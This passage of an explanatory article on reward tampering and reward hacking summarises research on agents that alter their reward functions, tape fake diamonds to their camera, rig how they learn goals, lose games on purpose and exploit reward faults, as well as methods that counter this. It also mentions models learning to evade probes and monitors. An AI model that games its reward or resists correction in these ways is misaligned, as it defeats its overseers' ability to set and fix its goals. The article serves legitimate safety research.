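| Current function, ignores changes | Passes the user, then collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

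The agent that plans for changes predicts that a correction would make it collect the diamond, which its current rule scores at −1, so it walks around the user. The agent that ignores changes plans as though it will keep collecting rocks whatever the user does. It expects a reward of 2 per step either way, so it has no reason to take a detour. Once corrected, it collects the diamond, and it may have to remove rocks it already put in the goal area.

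An agent that plans for changes to its rule will protect the rule from accidents, which is an advantage when the rule is right. In the 2016 paper, an agent that ignores such changes is indifferent to damaging its own decision-making. A Mars rover of this kind might drive into a rock and harm its computer. Designers who expect to find mistakes in their reward function would probably still prefer an agent that ignores changes.

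Both designs also rest on assumptions about what the reward function can affect. If other people or machines can read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that plans for changes might also alter the function to see how the user reacts, if the reaction would teach it something useful about the world.

### Fake diamonds

None of this stops an agent from feeding false inputs to a reward function that it leaves intact. Everitt and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that their chess result doesn't rule out an agent that hacks the chessboard program to report false wins. The current reward function would score those reports highly too.

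The same problem arises in the grid world where an agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, so a rule that counts the diamonds in view gives full reward for four fakes. In the diagram, the action can now affect the reward through the camera and its image, and fixing the reward function doesn't remove that route.

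Belief-based rewards, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, score what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows. An agent that plans ahead usually has a predictive model, which summarises all the agent's past actions and observations in a belief state. If the agent has taped four fakes to its lens, the model can account for them and still give a real diamond only, say, a 1% chance of being in the goal area, so the reward stays low. The agent still needs its camera, because pictures keep its beliefs accurate.

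The agent might respond by corrupting its beliefs. To prevent that, Everitt and colleagues use the same method, having the agent judge every future by its present predictive model and ignore later changes to that model. They show that such an agent has no incentive to influence the model, provided the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

Basing reward on a model's beliefs works only if the reward function can read those beliefs correctly. One predictive model might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would treat 90% confidence as 10% if retraining swapped the order. Developers don't choose how a neural network encodes its beliefs, so they would have to recheck the reward function whenever they retrained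 the model.

The model's beliefs must also cover the task. Keeping track of real diamonds helps a model predict its own camera view only if the diamonds might come into view again. In the grid world they can, because adding a fifth fake clears the lens. If nothing could clear it, the model could stop tracking the real diamonds without making worse predictions, and the reward function would then have no belief about them to use.

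### Choosing whom to ask

Many agents have to learn their reward function from people while they act, which lets them influence what they learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties of a learning process that would prevent this. A learning process turns the history of what the agent did and saw into probabilities for different reward functions. One property is that the process is unriggable, which means the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same under every policy.

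The process is uninfluenceable if the agent only learns facts about its environment, and those facts determine how likely each reward function is. In symbols, with a sum over all possible environments,

P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | environment) × P(environment | history)

The agent's actions can affect how much evidence it gets, but not what the evidence is about.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The same way of learning can have different properties, depending on what the child knows about the parents:

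| What the child knows | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father does | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not on what | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact. If the child knows that they disagree, it can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. If their answers are independent, the child can't expect to shift the result in either direction. But whenever the parents happen to disagree, the goal still depends on which one the child asks, and no fact about the parents determines it.

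Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: any unriggable process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. This result is only partly reassuring, because that uninfluenceable process may learn strange goals. For the child with independent parents, two answers of "banker" would have to mean that the correct reward is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

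An agent can reverse what it was supposed to learn even when the learning process is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, one for white winning and one for black winning, without swapping sides. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns reward when its opponent wins, which it can easily achieve by losing on purpose.

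### What the envelope would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose making the goal depend on what would have happened without the agent's influence. An agent that must maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note in an envelope within the next hour can write the note itself. This doesn't help if the agent must instead maximise the reward someone *would* have written had nobody switched it on, because its own note is no evidence of what that reward would have been.

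They tested this with Q-learning in a small grid, where each move costs 0.1. The father is one step from the start and the mother two, while money (10 for a banker) and a stethoscope (1 for a doctor) each lie one step away. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say if it went straight to her, and the researchers treat that as the right goal. The table gives the scores of the best policies:

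| The parents' answers | Ordinary agent, by its own estimate | Ordinary agent, true score | Counterfactual agent, true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the ordinary agent still walks over to ask her, because only her answer can make banking its goal. When both parents are certain to say "doctor", it asks neither and takes the money, because its learning process gives each career a 50% chance until it asks. When the parents' answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer, though the mother would have disagreed half the time.

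Everitt and colleagues also analyse direct learning, in which the agent treats people's answers as evidence about a fixed reward function that it never sees. As with other Bayesian methods, the designer must specify in advance how those answers relate to what people want. If the designer assumes that people always answer sensibly, the agent will misread answers that it has manipulated. The counterfactual method avoids that problem if the agent can learn what causes people to give the feedback they do. But the agent may then disregard a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined case.

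Neither method prevents an agent from seeking information in harmful ways, such as interrogating its user. Both also make later correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers have to settle a great deal beforehand. Everitt and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, an uninfluenceable learner that ignores possible changes to its own learning process. Such a learner would have no incentive to stop its user from replacing that process if the process caused trouble.

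### Testing each lesson before learning it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging by present values into a working algorithm. The agent has a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function, which estimates the rewards that will follow. Before it learns from a surprising experience, it checks what the experience would do to its behaviour:

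1. The agent acts and compares the reward it gets with its reward model's prediction. If they are close, it stores the experience and learns as usual.
2. If they differ, it trains two copies of itself for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It runs both copies from the same starting states. It scores each by adding up the predicted rewards and the estimated value of what follows, using its present reward model and value function.
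4. If the copy that learned from the experience scores at least as well, the agent stores the experience. Otherwise it discards the experience and starts a new episode.

In one test, the agent's job was to move a box upwards, but a faulty cell gave a bonus of 5 when the agent pressed it. Pressing it repeatedly moved the box down. A copy of the agent that had learned about the bonus kept pressing the cell, and the current reward model, which had not been trained on data that included the bonus, gave that copy a low score. In a version where the bonus didn't interfere with moving the box, the agent accepted every experience, so the check does not reject experiences just because they are unexpected.

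Opryshko and colleagues tested the new method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with a fault in its reward. In one task, for example, a robot arm could earn a reward of 50 by holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps, as if pressing a hidden button. Over ten runs per task, ordinary learners exploited the faults. In all seven tasks, the new method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

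Freezing the reward model after its initial training and removing the check is simpler and worked nearly as well. The agent matched true-reward training in five of the seven tasks. The check helped most clearly in a grid world where a shortcut brings a penalty only if a supervisor is present. There, the agent with the frozen model started taking the shortcut, while the agent with the check avoided it.

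In the remaining task, a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered. The method worked only when the researchers gave it a model of the world that the bucket couldn't fool, so the result doesn't show that the method can handle tampered inputs by itself. Most of the other tests also ran the two copies in the real simulator, although a learned model was good enough in the box task.

The method also needs some initial data without any hacking. For the grid worlds, the researchers first trained the agent in versions without the loophole. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely trigger the faults. Without initial training, the method did no better than an ordinary learner in the box task. On the robots, the checks made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

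If the agent's scores are never wrong by more than ε, it is also guaranteed in theory to reject any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε. But nobody can measure ε without knowing the true reward, and the guarantee covers one experience at a time, so many small losses could still add up.

### Good enough to protect?

All these methods preserve or rely on something the designer supplied at the start, which may be wrong, as it was for the agent that protected its reward for rocks. The 2016 paper concedes that safety against self-modification helps little if the original objective is bad. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their method wouldn't have stopped the CoastRunners boat, because a reward model trained on the game's points would score circling for more points highly.

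A method can also preserve the wrong human preferences, for example if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories by the time the system learns what he wants. Carroll and colleagues add that updating the reward model from time to time may not help, because a user the system has kept in that state may ask for more of the same.

The starting point doesn't have to be perfect, though. An agent that ignores changes to its reward function can start with the wrong one, as long as its user gets a chance to correct it. Opryshko and colleagues' method only has to score hacking below honest work. In the box task, 300 steps of initial training were enough in every run, although most agents hadn't yet learned the best policy.

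The other half of the objection is that the agent must contain a representation of its objective, which is a bigger obstacle for language models. A current-function agent can use its reward function to score an imagined future. A language model trained on test results usually can't, because the grader runs outside it. Everitt and colleagues analyze only the objective set by training, not whether a trained model pursues it.

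Developers can still use part of the idea by grading a coding agent with a copy of the tests saved before it started, though the agent could store the expected answers.

The experiments described here used grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models. Opryshko and colleagues' check would take a lot of compute to scale up. At their standard grid-world setting, the agent trains two copies for 5,000 updates each, so checking one suspicious experience takes 10,000 updates. That is practical for a tiny network, but a large language model would need a forecast that takes much less compute.

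Assistance games are the approach most similar to direct learning. In them, an assistant shares its user's reward function but is uncertain at first what that function is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that this removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's performance depends on the user's true reward and not on their feedback. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the framework to language models. Its agent considers several intentions the user might have, written in plain language, and weighs the benefit of a clarifying question against the trouble it causes the user. The agent plans with a fixed model of how users respond, and a wrong model could mislead it, as in direct learning.

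Some researchers also train language models on rewards computed from the models' internal activity, which is the closest thing so far to a belief-based reward. *Features as Rewards* (2026) rewards factually correct claims using probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal features. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) combines the ordinary task reward with a score based on the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it uses.

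But reading a reward from inside a model doesn't make the reward tamper-proof. Everitt and colleagues' argument requires an agent that judges possible futures by its current beliefs, whereas ordinary training reinforces anything that raises the score. If a model is trained on the output of a probe that reads its own internal states, it could learn states that the probe misreads, just as other models have learned to evade monitors.
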